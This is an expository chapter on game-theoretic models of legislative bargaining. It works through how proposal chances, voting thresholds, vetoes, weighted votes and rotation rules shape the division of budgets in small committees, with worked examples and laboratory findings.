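Patience does not help the median member against a permanent proposer, because voting no only brings her another proposal of 80. Cho and Duggan report that Primo found the same in a model with one proposer and one voter. Under the random draw, patience helps her because she can wait for her own turn to propose. The other two members know this and make less extreme proposals, so she also has less to fear if the draw picks one of them. With δ at 0.9, the budget is on average 10 units from her ideal. Against a permanent high spender, raising the existing budget from 20 to 40 would also leave the budget 10 units from her ideal.

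When the committee divides money, Ana can always replace a demanding colleague with one who will accept less. She can't do that here, because every majority for a change needs the median member or somebody who agrees with that member.

Banks and Duggan's *A Bargaining Model of Collective Choice* (2000) extended the Baron–Ferejohn model from money to policies and proved that stationary equilibria exist. When policies lie on a single line and members become very patient, every proposal that can pass in such an equilibrium approaches the median member's ideal. The model assumes that having no agreement is bad for everyone. Their later *A General Bargaining Model of Legislative Policy-making* allowed the existing policy to be any policy, as in the example above. In that version, members who dislike risk reach agreement at once unless the existing policy is already in the core, in which case delay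 changes nothing.

Both results assume stationary strategies. In the 2009 published version of their paper, Cho and Duggan proved that, even without this assumption, the outcome on a line approaches the median as members become more patient. Patience has the opposite effect when members divide money.

Their proof considers the policies furthest from the median that could ever pass. To pass such a policy, a proposer needs the vote of at least one member for whom it is the worst outcome that could ever pass. But that member could vote no, wait for a turn as proposer and offer the median's ideal policy. If she is patient enough, she prefers this prospect to the worst outcome, so she votes no and the policy fails.

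The argument depends on several conditions:

- Every member's chance of proposing must stay above some fixed minimum, whatever has happened before. The chances need not be equal, and they may change in response to earlier proposals and votes.
- Members must dislike risk, in the sense that each further step from their ideal hurts more than the last.
- All members must become patient at roughly the same rate.
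- Members do not randomise their proposals or votes. Cho and Duggan say that random proposals would make little difference, but random votes would create difficulties for the proof.

A strict rotation violates the condition on recognition because it gives most members no chance of proposing next. The theorem does cover lotteries that come arbitrarily close to a rotation.

The three-member committee shows why the minimum matters. If the draw includes only the members who want 10 and 90, the outcome is 20 or 80, however patient the median member is. If she has a one-in-ten chance of proposing and δ is 0.99, the other two can move the budget only about 9 units from her ideal. A small chance of proposing can keep the budget close to her ideal if she is patient enough, but a smaller chance requires more patience.

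The outcome also depends on the voting procedure. Osborne finds that if members can see one another's votes, most policies on the line can be equilibrium outcomes, because members can reward or punish each other for their votes. If members see only the result of the vote, the outcome is near the median when they are patient. Cho and Duggan get the median even with public votes, but they assume that members vote one after another and that there is always some chance that the median member votes first and the rest alternate between the two sides.

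Patience matters less under an evolving default in which only the last winning proposal takes effect. *Voting with Random Proposers* (Gersbach and Valkanova, 2024) shows that, under this procedure, random proposers bring a large group to the median within a few rounds, often within two.

These results for the median concern policies that lie on a single line, but many bills cover more than one issue. A spending bill, for instance, may set a total and also decide which districts get the money. With several issues the core is typically empty, and the proposer can again give one majority what it wants at the expense of everyone else.

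## Unequal chances of proposing, voting thresholds and vetoes

A member with a better chance of proposing than her colleagues can have a smaller expected share. Suppose that in each round of the two-round game, Ana has a 40 per cent chance of proposing, Ben 35 per cent and Clara 25 per cent. They lose nothing by waiting, and everyone gets zero if the second proposal fails.

Whoever proposes in round two keeps all 100 units, so in round one Ana needs at least 40 units to vote for someone else's proposal, Ben needs 35 and Clara needs 25. Ana and Ben would each offer Clara 25 units because she accepts the smallest share, and Clara would offer Ben 35.

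| First proposer | Chance | Ana gets | Ben gets | Clara gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40% | 75 | 0 | 25 |
| Ben | 35% | 0 | 75 | 25 |
| Clara | 25% | 0 | 35 | 65 |
| Expected share | | 30 | 35 | 35 |

Ana has the lowest expected share because winning her vote takes the largest offer, so neither Ben nor Clara makes her one. Even a slight advantage in the lottery can hurt her. With chances of 34, 33 and 33 per cent, Ben and Clara would always make their offers to each other, and Ana would get 67 when she proposed and nothing otherwise. Her expected share would be 22.8, compared with 33⅓ if all three were equally likely to propose and chose partners by coin toss. If Ben and Clara split the remaining chance equally, Ana needs about a 46 per cent chance of proposing to get back to 33⅓.

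### Testing the prediction with students

Lee and Sethi tested whether a higher chance of being chosen to propose lowers people's earnings in practice. In Amsterdam, 198 students played 30 games each, in groups of three that changed after every game. Each group had up to two rounds to divide €60. When the members' chances of proposing are 36, 33 and 31 per cent, the theory predicts average payoffs of €14.90, €19.80 and €25.30 respectively, so the member least likely to propose should earn the most.

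The experiment had four treatments:

- In the baseline, the chances were the same in both rounds, and the students made all the proposals and cast all the votes.
- In a second version, the chances in round two were 70, 26 and 4 per cent. This made the least likely proposer's vote very cheap, at about €2.40, and the theory predicted the highest payoff for the middle member.
- In a third version, a computer replaced round two. If the first proposal failed, the computer drew one member and gave her the whole €60.
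- In a fourth version, a computer cast the votes. In round one it accepted any share at least as large as the member's continuation value, and in round two it accepted everything.

A higher chance of proposing reduced average payoffs only in the treatment with an automated second round. There, the member most likely to propose earned €20.20 on average, while the member with the middle chance earned €22.33. The difference was no longer statistically significant in the last five games. Even in this treatment, the member least likely to propose earned the least, about €17.50, although the theory predicted that she would earn the most.

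This is mainly because the students did not avoid the most likely proposer. The table shows how often first-round proposals gave each member a positive share, counting the proposer's own share.

| | Highest chance of proposing | Middle chance | Lowest chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 36% | 64% | 100% |
| Baseline | 86% | 84% | 70% |
| Changed chances in round two | 86% | 87% | 84% |
| Automated second round | 76% | 87% | 74% |
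| Automated votes | 88% | 85% | 70% |

Many proposals gave something to everyone. When students paid only one colleague, they often chose the one with the better chance of proposing, especially if their own chance was high. With experience, they more often chose the other colleague, as predicted, but in the last five games about 40 per cent of these proposals still paid the wrong one, and more than half did when a computer cast the votes.

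In the baseline, the likeliest proposer would in theory save only €1.20 by choosing the right partner. In the version with changed chances, the saving was €13.20, but students still often chose the wrong partner. Lee and Sethi suggest that people may prefer partners similar to themselves, may use the probabilities as a convenient cue, or may feel that a member with a high chance of proposing deserves more. Their experiment could not separate these explanations.

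In the second half of the experiment, students could also spend up to €1 to improve their odds of getting the role they wanted. Between 30 and 40 per cent spent nothing in the last five games. Of those who paid, more than 70 per cent wanted the role with the highest chance of proposing, even in the treatment where the middle role had earned more.

### Unequal chances without a last round

The disadvantage of being the most likely proposer depends on the deadline. In the two-round game, the share Ana would accept in return for her vote depends only on her chance of proposing in the last round. Without a last round, it depends on everything she can expect later, including offers from other proposers. If Ben and Clara never offered her a share, her expected share would fall until she would accept little enough for them to want her vote.

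The following calculation applies the Baron–Ferejohn model to three members with δ at 1. Suppose all three have an expected share of 33⅓. Every vote then costs 33⅓, and any proposer keeps 66⅔. A member who proposes with probability p must therefore be a paid partner with probability r, where

66⅔ × p + 33⅓ × r = 33⅓, so r = 1 − 2p.

If Ana, Ben and Clara have chances of proposing of 40, 35 and 25 per cent, they are partners 20, 30 and 50 per cent of the time, respectively. Proposers are willing to choose partners in these proportions because all three would accept the same share in return for their vote. A lower chance of being a partner exactly offsets a higher chance of proposing.

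This works as long as no member's chance of proposing exceeds one half, since r can't be negative. If Ana's chance p is above one half, the others never pay her. Let v be her expected share of a total of 1, and let x be the price of Ben's or Clara's vote. Ana gets 1 − x when she proposes and nothing otherwise, so

v = p(1 − x).

Ben and Clara share what Ana does not expect to get, so x = (1 − v)/2. Substituting this gives

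v = p(1 + v)/2, and therefore v = p/(2 − p).

When Ana proposes, she keeps 1 − x, which equals 1/(2 − p). If p is 0.8, she keeps 5/6 when she proposes and has an expected share of 2/3, while Ben and Clara expect 1/6 each. These shares don't depend on how Ben and Clara split the remaining 20 per cent chance of proposing. If Ben has 15 per cent and Clara has 5, Clara is chosen as a partner more often, which makes up for her lower chance of proposing.

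In the table, Ben and Clara have equal chances, and the total is 100 units.

| Ana's chance of proposing | Her expected share, two rounds | Her expected share, no last round | What she keeps as proposer, no last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 22.8 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| 40% | 28 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| 50% | 37.5 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| 60% | 48 | 42.9 | 71.4 |
| 80% | 72 | 66.7 | 83.3 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 |

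Patient members can therefore have equal expected shares even if their chances of proposing aren't exactly equal. The odds still affect how each member's share varies. If Ana has a 50 per cent chance of proposing and Clara has a 25 per cent chance, both average 33⅓. Ana gets 66⅔ half the time and nothing the other half. Clara gets 66⅔ a quarter of the time, 33⅓ half the time and nothing a quarter of the time.

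When members are impatient, coalition partners get less and proposing becomes more valuable, so expected shares stay equal over a narrower range of proposal chances. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, they are equal only if every member's chance of proposing is between about 8 and 48 per cent.

Eraslan proved that in the game without a last round, a member with a higher chance of proposing never has a lower expected share than a member with a lower chance. Lee and Sethi cite a result by Montero in which a member nevertheless gains by giving part of her chance of proposing to a colleague. The share needed to win her vote becomes smaller relative to the shares needed to win the others' votes, so proposers include her more often.

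### Requiring more votes

Now give all n members an equal chance again and change the voting threshold. If a proposal needs q votes, the proposer must win q − 1 besides her own. Each costs δ/n, as it does under majority rule, so she keeps

1 − δ(q − 1)/n.

Celik and Karabay (2016), in *Veto Players and Equilibrium Uniqueness in the Baron-Ferejohn Model*, analyse this game for any threshold q short of unanimity. They prove that in every stationary equilibrium each member has an expected share of 1/n and is in the winning coalition, as proposer or partner, with probability q/n. Raising the threshold therefore leaves each member's expected share unchanged but makes a member less likely to end up with nothing.

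For nine members dividing 100 units, the formula gives these results:

| Votes required | Proposer keeps, δ = 0.9 | Proposal power, δ = 0.9 | Proposal power, δ = 1 | Members who get nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 55 | 50 | 4 |
| 6 | 50 | 43.8 | 37.5 | 3 |
| 7 | 40 | 32.5 | 25 | 2 |
| 8 | 30 | 21.3 | 12.5 | 1 |
| 9 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Under unanimity, proposal power is 1 − δ for a committee of any size. The proposer gains only what the group saves by not waiting another round, and this gain disappears as members become patient.

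The odds of the lottery matter much more under unanimity. Suppose a member proposes with probability p and has an expected share of v. When she proposes, she pays the others δ(1 − v) in total and keeps the rest. When somebody else proposes, she gets δv. Therefore

v = p[1 − δ(1 − v)] + (1 − p)δv,

which simplifies to v = p whenever δ is below 1. A member with a 40 per cent chance of proposing can expect 40 per cent of the money.

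Under unanimity, with chances of proposing of 40, 35 and 25 per cent and δ at 0.9, Ana gets 46 if she proposes and 36 if she votes. Ben gets 41.5 or 31.5, and Clara gets 32.5 or 22.5. Each gains only 10 units by proposing, but Clara gets less than Ana on average. Under majority rule with the same odds, all three have an expected share of 33⅓, but the proposer gets 70, one of the others gets 30 and the third gets nothing. Moving from unanimity to majority rule therefore makes unequal odds less of a problem and an unlucky draw more of one.

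The calculation for three members generalises to thresholds between these two. Patient members have equal expected shares as long as nobody's chance of proposing exceeds 1/(n − q + 1). In a committee of five, this limit is one third if three votes are needed and one half if four are needed. In a committee of 101 under majority rule, it is 1 in 51, about twice an equal chance.

### Delay under unanimity

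Unanimity restrains the proposer well, but *The Calculus of Consent* (Buchanan and Tullock, 1962) gives the classic argument against using it for every decision. A higher threshold protects members from decisions that harm them, but it also makes agreement harder to reach, because any member can hold out for more when the group needs every vote. People who don't yet know which side of future issues they will be on may therefore prefer a lower threshold.

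This argument assumes that members are more willing to reject a proposal under unanimity than under majority rule. They might be less willing, since nobody wants to be the only person blocking a proposal. Miller and Vanberg, in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, examined this with students at Oxford. Groups of three divided £20, which shrank by 10 per cent after each failed vote. The theory predicts that the first proposal always passes, with the proposer keeping 70 per cent under majority rule and 40 per cent under unanimity.

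Miller and Vanberg found that individual students were more likely to reject offers under unanimity. Proposals would have failed more often anyway because they needed an extra vote, and the higher rate of rejection added to the delay. Unanimity also led to more equal divisions, but the groups shared a smaller total.

Delay can sometimes benefit the group. Suppose Ana, Ben and Clara can divide 100 units today or 120 tomorrow, which is the last round, and they value a unit equally on either day. Ana proposes today. Each of them has an equal chance of proposing tomorrow and taking all 120, so waiting is worth 40 to each. Under majority rule, Ana gives Ben 40 today and keeps 60, and the group forgoes the extra 20 units. Under unanimity, she would have to give Ben and Clara 40 each and would keep only 20, so she prefers to wait, as do the others.

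Eraslan and Merlo proved a general version of this result, which *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (2022) describes and tests in the laboratory. When the sum to be divided changes at random between rounds, unanimity always leads to an efficient outcome in equilibrium, but majority rule may not. Under majority rule, members may settle too early because they can take a share now and might be left out later. The case for a lower threshold is therefore strongest when delay can only reduce the sum.

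### A veto for one member

Unanimity gives everyone a veto, but many committees give one only to certain members, such as the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Suppose Ana, Ben and Clara decide by majority, but nothing can pass without Ana's vote. They have equal chances of proposing, δ is 0.9, and there is no last round.

Ana can pass a proposal with either colleague's vote, so Ben and Clara compete by accepting less, but when Ben proposes, he can't replace Ana's vote with Clara's. In equilibrium, Ana has an expected share of 73⅓, and the others expect 13⅓ each. When Ana proposes, she therefore gives one of them 12 and keeps 88, while Ben or Clara has to give her 66 and keeps 34. Ana's average share across the three possible proposers is (88 + 66 + 66)/3, which equals her expected 73⅓.

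The veto is worth even more to a patient member, who loses less when using it delays agreement. With δ at 0.99, Ana expects 96 of the 100 units. Winter proved in *Voting and vetoing* (1996) that members without a veto get nothing in equilibrium. He also studied weakening veto holders by setting a deadline or by adding members without a veto.

A deadline and a larger committee each reduce Ana's expected share in the example. With a limit of two rounds and δ at 0.9, the proposer in round one must offer 30 for any member's vote, because even Ana would accept zero in the last round. Her expected share falls from 73⅓ to 43⅓. If the committee instead has no deadline but grows to five members, with three votes required and only Ana holding a veto, her expected share is about 58.

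A committee could also let Ana propose less often. Let p be her chance of proposing, and let Ben and Clara split the rest equally. If v is her expected share, she keeps 1 − δ(1 − v)/2 when she proposes and gets δv when somebody else does. Solving for v gives

v = p(2 − δ)/(2 − 2δ + pδ).

The table compares this with her expected share if she has no veto, again with δ at 0.9.

| Ana's chance of proposing | Expected share without a veto | Expected share with a veto |
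|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| 8⅓% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 20% | 33.3 | 57.9 |
| 33⅓% | 33.3 | 73.3 |
| 50% | 35.5 | 84.6 |
| 80% | 68.8 | 95.7 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 |

The veto adds nothing to Ana's expected share at the lowest and highest chances of proposing in the table. If she rarely proposes, she would accept such a small share in return for her vote that the others would include her even without a veto. If she always proposes, she takes everything with or without a veto. In between, the veto can more than double her expected share.

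Proposal rights and veto rights therefore can't be valued separately. McCarty (2000), in *Proposal rights, veto rights, and political bargaining*, made this point with a model that allows very general combinations of the two, and warned that researchers who ignore their interaction can draw the wrong conclusions about either. For example, someone who studied only committees where the veto holder almost never proposes might conclude that vetoes are harmless.

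*Veto power in committees*, an experiment by Kagel, Sung and Winter, found that groups with a veto player took longer to decide and reached less consensus. The veto substantially increased the proposer's power, and players without a veto were much more willing to compromise than veto players. According to Miller and Vanberg, veto players got larger shares when they proposed and when they only voted.

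A veto that other members can override is weaker. The US president can veto a bill, but two thirds of each chamber can pass it anyway, so a proposer in Congress can either satisfy the president or assemble a larger coalition. McCarty (2000), in *Presidential Pork*, added an executive veto to the Baron–Ferejohn model to study whether it reduces spending on projects for particular districts. He found that the effect depends heavily on what the president wants and how the bargaining works. Cameron, in *The Presidential Veto*, explains that a president with a regional base will use the veto to protect that base. In McCarty's analysis, the veto may cut district spending modestly, but it is more likely to move the money elsewhere. Cameron notes that nobody had yet tested this prediction.

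Limiting how often a veto player proposes protects the other members less well when the default evolves. Nunnari shows in *Dynamic Legislative Bargaining with Veto Power* that the veto player eventually gets almost everything in this setting, and that reducing her ability to propose only slows this down.

### Members with different numbers of votes

Some committees give members different numbers of votes. Suppose Ana has two votes and Ben, Clara and Dan have one each. A proposal needs three of the five votes to pass. All four are equally likely to propose, and they lose nothing by waiting.

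A proposer with one vote needs two more. He can get both from Ana or one from each of his two other colleagues. If he had to offer Ana more than those two combined, no proposer in his position would choose her, and if he could offer her less, every one would. In equilibrium, she must therefore be offered exactly twice as much as a member with one vote. The expected shares are 40 for Ana and 20 for each of the others, in proportion to their votes, although all four have the same chance of proposing.

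In *Legislative Bargaining Under Weighted Voting*, Snyder, Ting and Ansolabehere (2001) proved this result for a version of the Baron–Ferejohn model with a very large number of voters, and found the same logic in small examples. In the usual case, a member's expected share rises with more votes but not with a slightly higher chance of proposing.

The exception arises when enough members have many votes. A proposer may then never need the small members' votes, so their expected shares come only from their own turns to propose. With equal chances of proposing, those turns can still give them expected shares larger than their shares of the votes. Unlike in the usual case, they gain from a better chance of proposing but not from a few more votes. If each member's chance of proposing matches her share of the votes, there is again an equilibrium with proportional expected shares.

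Snyder and colleagues applied the model to the original Council of Ministers of the European Community. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two, and Luxembourg had one. A measure needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg's vote could never make a difference, because the other countries' votes always added up to an even number. If that number was below 12, it was at most 10, and Luxembourg could only bring the total to 11.

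The Banzhaf index, which measures how often a member's votes turn a losing coalition into a winning one, therefore gives Luxembourg no power. In the bargaining model, however, Luxembourg proposes one time in six and then keeps about 29 per cent of the total. It gets nothing otherwise, so its expected share is 4.8 per cent. The three largest countries expect 23.8 per cent each, and Belgium and the Netherlands expect 11.9 per cent each. These shares are close to the countries' shares of the votes, but the result assumes that every country is equally likely to propose.

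Realised shares do not match votes even where expected shares match them exactly. In the example with four members, Ana keeps 80 when she proposes, and a member with one vote keeps 60 when proposing. *Legislative Bargaining under Weighted Voting* (Snyder, Ting and Ansolabehere, 2005), the published version of the article, likewise predicts that the party that forms a coalition government receives a disproportionate share.

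### Choosing the odds to fit a target

A committee that dislikes the effects of its voting rule could try to correct them through the lottery that picks the proposer. Kalandrakis proved in 2006 that, in the model, for any division of the money, some set of recognition probabilities makes that division the members' expected shares in a stationary equilibrium. This holds however patient each member is, and under any voting rule where adding members to a winning coalition leaves it winning.

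The proof starts from the division the committee wants. Each member's share in that division, multiplied by her discount factor, is the least she will accept for her vote. These amounts determine which winning coalition each proposer can form by giving away the least, and how much she would keep. The last step is to choose the members' chances of proposing so that these proposals average out to the division the committee wants.

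If a member's average share is below her target, the committee can raise her chance of proposing and lower someone else's. A member who never proposes gets at most the smallest share that would win her vote, which is no higher than her target. So anyone whose average is above target must have some chance of proposing, which the committee can reduce. Kalandrakis used a fixed-point theorem to prove that some set of proposal chances gives every member at least her target on average. Because the shares always add up to the whole sum, each member then averages exactly her target.

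In one of his examples, the committee has four members and δ is 0.5. Dan has a veto, and two of the other three members must also agree. Each member should get 25 units on average, so a proposer must offer 12.5 for each vote. Any proposer gives that amount to two colleagues and keeps 75. Dan gets 12.5 whenever someone else proposes, so he needs only a 20 per cent chance of proposing to average 25. The others sometimes get nothing when someone else proposes, so they need higher chances of 30, 26 and 24 per cent.

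Another example has a dictator, whose vote alone decides whether a proposal passes. She is also more patient than her two colleagues, with a δ of 0.75 to their 0.25. Her target share is only one ninth of the money, and theirs is four ninths each. To get her vote, a colleague who proposes has to pay her one twelfth of the total and keeps the rest. She reaches her target if she proposes one time in 33 and her colleagues split the remaining chance equally. (The 2004 working paper prints one in 36, but its own equations give one in 33.) She could reject every offer, but she would almost always face the same offer in the next round.

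The voting rule still matters under the theorem, since changing it while keeping the odds of proposing fixed generally changes the shares. But a committee can't always correct an unequal lottery by changing the rule. If two equally impatient members each propose half the time, no voting rule gives one of them everything.

To use the theorem, a committee would need to know how patient its members are. In the three-member committee where only Ana has a veto, she has an equal expected share if she proposes one time in four when δ is 0.5, one time in 12 when δ is 0.9, and about one time in 100 when δ is 0.99. A lottery designed for impatient members would therefore give a veto holder far more than an equal share if the members were patient.

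The theorem also concerns only averages over the draw. In the four-member example, the lottery gives everyone the same expected share despite Dan's veto, but in each decision the proposer still keeps 75 units and one member gets nothing.

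## Rotation compared with a random draw

In the two-round game, the first proposer kept 70 of the 100 units if a lottery chose the next proposer after the vote, but all 100 if members knew in advance who would propose next. The same thing happens in a game without a last round, so the deadline is not the cause.

### Three members in a known order

Suppose Ana, Ben and Clara propose in that order, then start again with Ana. They divide 100 units by majority vote under a closed rule, everyone gets zero until a proposal passes, and δ is 0.9.

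Ana needs one vote besides her own. If her draft fails, Ben proposes next, and he also needs one other vote. Clara would demand a lot from him because she proposes right after him, while Ana would demand little because her next turn comes later. Ben would therefore seek Ana's vote and leave Clara with nothing. Clara foresees this, so she votes for Ana's draft even if it gives her nothing.

The same reasoning applies to every later draft. Ana would vote for Ben's draft even if it gave her nothing, because if it failed, Clara would leave her out in the following round. Each proposer can therefore keep all 100 units. Clara's turn is only two rounds away, but it is worth nothing to her now because Ben's draft would pass first.

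Proposers would not instead pay the member who is next in line. Suppose they all did, at a price of x. Clara would then expect x from Ben in the next round, which is worth 0.9x to her now. Ana could win Clara's vote for 0.9x instead of paying Ben x, so she would stop paying Ben.

### The general result

Ali and colleagues studied committees where a proposal needs q of n votes, with q less than n. They proved that if members can always rule out at least q of their number as the next proposer, the current proposer keeps everything in every stationary equilibrium. If there is a deadline, she keeps everything in every equilibrium that backward induction allows. Members may differ in patience and in their chances of proposing, as long as each prefers a unit now to a unit later.

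A rotation meets this condition because it rules out everyone except the next member in line. A lottery can also meet it if the committee of three draws the next proposer just before each vote instead of just after it. Every member still has a one-in-three chance of being drawn in each round, but the first proposer's share rises from 70 to 100. The condition depends only on what members know about the next round's proposer when they vote.

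The proof shows that any payment to a colleague would require ever larger payments in later rounds. Suppose a committee of five needs three votes, δ is 0.9, and the most Ana pays any colleague is 10 units.

1. Ana needs two votes and buys the cheapest ones. At least three of her four colleagues must therefore demand 10 or more, or she could have paid less.
2. At least three of the five members cannot propose next. Three and three make six, so at least one member, say Dan, demands 10 or more and also cannot propose next.
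3. Dan can get money in the next round only from somebody else's proposal. Since he has to wait for it, some possible proposer must offer him at least 10/0.9, or 11.1 units.
4. The same argument applies to that proposer, so somebody must offer at least 12.3 units in the round after that. After 22 rounds, the required payment exceeds the 100 units available.

Ana therefore can't be paying anybody anything. The argument works for any starting payment, however small.

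In equilibrium, everyone expects the proposer to take everything, and the members who are not next in line vote yes. They gain nothing by voting no, because the next proposer would then take all the money.

Ben could do better if he could make a binding promise. In the two-round game where Ana proposes first and Ben second, suppose Ben commits to keeping 49 units in round two and giving Clara 51. Waiting is now worth 44.1 to Ben and 45.9 to Clara, so Ana has to give Ben 44.1 and keeps only 55.9. If Ben can't commit, everyone knows he would take all 100 units in round two. Ali and colleagues conclude that the first proposer's power depends on the next proposer's inability to commit.

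If the lottery is equal, an early announcement leaves expected shares unchanged but makes members who dislike risk worse off. For patient members who value a share at its square root, an ordinary lottery is worth the same as receiving 20 units for certain, as in the earlier example. With an early announcement, each member has a one-in-three chance of receiving 100 units and otherwise gets nothing, which is worth the same as receiving 11.1 units for certain.

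Ali and colleagues warned in the 2014 version of their paper that rules requiring members to take turns, and reforms meant to make procedures more transparent, can lead to less equal outcomes. A committee can avoid this without secrecy by publishing the odds in advance and drawing the next proposer in public, as long as it holds the draw after the vote on the current proposal.

### What partial information is worth

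Members may have only partial information about who will propose next. Suppose that before each vote, the committee of three learns each member's chance of proposing next. From lowest to highest, the chances are λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃. Which member has which chance is random and changes every round, and δ is very close to 1.

Let P be the average share of a total of 1 that a proposer keeps. The other two members then get (1 − P)/2 each on average. If the current proposal fails, a member whose chance of proposing next is λ expects

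w = λP + (1 − λ)(1 − P)/2.

The proposer seeks the vote of the colleague who expects less. Two times in three, one of her colleagues has the lowest chance, λ₁, and she pays that colleague w₁. One time in three, she has the lowest chance herself and must pay w₂ to the colleague with λ₂. Her average payment is therefore

1 − P = (2w₁ + w₂)/3.

Substituting for w₁ and w₂ and solving for P gives the formula that Ali and colleagues report:

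P = (2λ₁ + λ₂ + 3)/(6λ₁ + 3λ₂ + 3).

| Members' chances of proposing next | Average share the first proposer keeps |
|---|---|
| 33⅓%, 33⅓%, 33⅓% | 66.7 |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 71.4 |
| 0%, 50%, 50% | 77.8 |
| 10%, 20%, 70% | 81.0 |
| 1%, 1%, 98% | 98.1 |
| 0%, 0%, 100% | 100 |

The most likely next proposer has a 50 per cent chance in both the second and third rows, but the first proposer keeps more when the remaining 50 per cent is split unevenly. She needs only one other vote, so she benefits when one colleague is very unlikely to propose next.

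The share a proposer keeps also depends on who is ruled out as the next proposer, which the averages don't show and which matters for choosing a rule. Suppose members know that one of the three will not propose next and that the other two are equally likely to. If Ben is ruled out, Ana can win his vote for 11.1 units and keep 88.9. If Ana herself is ruled out, both colleagues have an even chance of proposing next, and she keeps only 55.6, less than the 66.7 she would keep if nobody knew anything about who would propose next.

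For large committees, Ali and colleagues derived a formula for the case where members can rule out a certain fraction of the committee and everyone else is equally likely to propose next. With patient members, it gives these shares:

| Fraction of members ruled out | Proposer keeps, simple majority | Proposer keeps, two-thirds majority |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 33.3 |
| 25% | 60 | 37.5 |
| 40% | 75 | 42.9 |
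| 50% | 100 | 50 |
| 60% | 100 | 66.7 |
| 66⅔% | 100 | 100 |

The proposer's share rises slowly at first, then steeply as the fraction of members who can be ruled out as the next proposer approaches the voting threshold. A rule that lets members rule out a few colleagues therefore does limited harm in a large committee, but one that leaves only half the members as possible next proposers gives the current proposer everything under a simple majority. A higher threshold protects members when the next proposer is moderately predictable, but under a full rotation the current proposer takes everything at any threshold short of unanimity.

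Members don't need to be certain either. Suppose that q members each have at most a small chance ε of proposing next, and that this predictability has at most a small chance ρ of ending in any round. Ali and colleagues proved that the first proposer then offers no colleague more than

δ(ε + ρ)/(1 − δ(1 − ε − ρ)),

where δ is the discount factor of the most patient member. If ε is 1 per cent, ρ is zero and δ is 0.9, the limit is 8.3 of 100 units. With δ at 0.99, it is 49.7, so the guarantee is weak when members are very patient. The actual payment may be much smaller, as in the row of the first table where two members have a 1 per cent chance each and the proposer still keeps 98.1.

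### Unanimity, vetoes and fallbacks

Under unanimity, Ana can't exclude Ben, who proposes next. With the three members in a fixed order and δ at 0.9, Ben will accept 0.9 times what he would keep as the next proposer. Clara will accept 0.9 times what Ben would then have to offer her. Ana therefore keeps 36.9, Ben gets 33.2 and Clara gets 29.9. Under an ordinary random draw with unanimity, the proposer keeps 40 and the others get 30 each, so rotation restrains the proposer slightly more in this case. All three shares approach one third as members become more patient.

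A veto protects only the member who holds it. Suppose the same three members decide by majority, but nothing can pass without Ana's vote. When Clara proposes, Ana is next in line for all 100 units, so Clara must offer her 90. When Ben proposes, Ana can wait for the 90 units Clara would offer, so he must offer her 81. When Ana proposes, she can still win Clara's vote without giving her anything. If a draw decides where the rotation starts, Ana's expected share is 90.3, compared with 73⅓ when the committee draws a proposer again after every failed vote. Ali and colleagues proved more generally that, if members can always rule out q members as the next proposer, the first proposer gives nothing to anyone without a veto.

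A good fallback may not protect members. Suppose Ana, Ben and Clara each propose once, in that order, and lose nothing by waiting. If all three drafts fail, they get 20, 30 and 50 respectively.

- In round three, Clara would pay Ana 20 and keep 80.
- In round two, Ana therefore expects 20 from waiting and Clara expects 80. Ben would pay Ana 20 and keep 80.
- In round one, Clara expects nothing from Ben's draft, so she accepts nothing from Ana, who keeps all 100.

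In a single vote with the same fallbacks, Ana had to pay Ben 30. Here she pays nobody, and Clara votes for a draft that gives her nothing, although she would get 50 if every draft failed. Clara's good fallback makes her strong in round three, so Ben leaves her out in round two, and that makes her weak in round one. Ali and colleagues proved a similar result for majority votes in committees with at least seven patient members and at least three rounds, provided no two fallbacks are equal and every bare majority could gain from an agreement.

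They also considered members who dislike inequality. Such a member may still accept a draft that gives everything to Ana, because if the next proposer is going to take everything too, a no vote only replaces one unequal division with another. When the committee announces each proposer one round ahead, the first proposer's share still approaches the whole sum as members become more patient. If members dislike inequality enough, then before the first draw they would all be better off never reaching an agreement, but they can't commit to that.

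### Taking turns from one decision to the next

When the drafting role instead rotates each year, and each drafter takes everything in her year, their totals even out over a full rotation only if the yearly decisions are about equally important.

Suppose a committee's three members take turns drafting its annual budget. Ana drafts one of 50 units this year, Ben one of 100 next year and Clara one of 300 the year after. Each gets one turn, but Clara drafts two thirds of the total. Drawing lots for the order would give each member an expected total of 150, but one would still end up with 300 and another with 50. Repeating the rotation may not even out the totals. If the large budget comes up every third year, Clara drafts it every time.

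Choosing the second drafter by lot, and only after the first draft has failed, reduces this problem. With δ at 0.9, each year's drafter then keeps 70 per cent instead of everything. If drafters choose their partners by coin toss, the average totals are 95 for Ana, 122.5 for Ben and 232.5 for Clara. Clara still gets the most, but less than 52 per cent of the total.

### Drawing without replacement

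Kim studied a draw without replacement, in which failed proposers sit out until everyone has had a turn. This rule falls between a lottery and a rotation. Before the first vote, it bars only the current proposer from proposing next, and that exclusion is what weakens her.

In the simplest version, each member gets one turn to propose, and everyone gets zero if all the drafts fail. Suppose there are five members and a draft needs three votes to pass. From round three onwards, the proposer can keep everything, because at least two colleagues have already used their turns and will vote for any draft. In round two, only the first proposer has used her turn, so the second proposer gets her vote without offering her anything but must offer a share to one other member.

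The first proposer would therefore get nothing if her draft failed, and her four colleagues would share the whole sum equally on average. Each expects 25 units, which are worth 22.5 now when δ is 0.9. She gives two of them 22.5 each and keeps 55. Under majority rule, a first proposer needs the votes of half her colleagues, and that half together expects half the total, so she keeps a share of 1 − δ/2 whatever the size of the committee.

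If everyone returns to the draw after a full cycle, a member who has used her turn still has something to wait for. With three members and δ at 0.9, the calculation starts from the last draft of a cycle:

- In round three, all three members can be drawn next, so a vote costs 30, as in the ordinary lottery. The proposer pays one of the two colleagues, chosen by lot.
- In round two, the first proposer has an even chance of getting those 30 units, which is worth 13.5 to her after discounting. The second proposer pays her 13.5 and keeps 86.5.
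- In round one, each colleague has an even chance of proposing next and keeping 86.5. That is worth 38.9 now, so the first proposer pays 38.9 and keeps 61.1.

The table compares the first proposer's share under majority rule with δ at 0.9.

| Who proposes if a draft fails | Three members | Five members |
|---|---|---|
| The next member in a known order | 100 | 100 |
| Any member, by equal draw | 70 | 64 |
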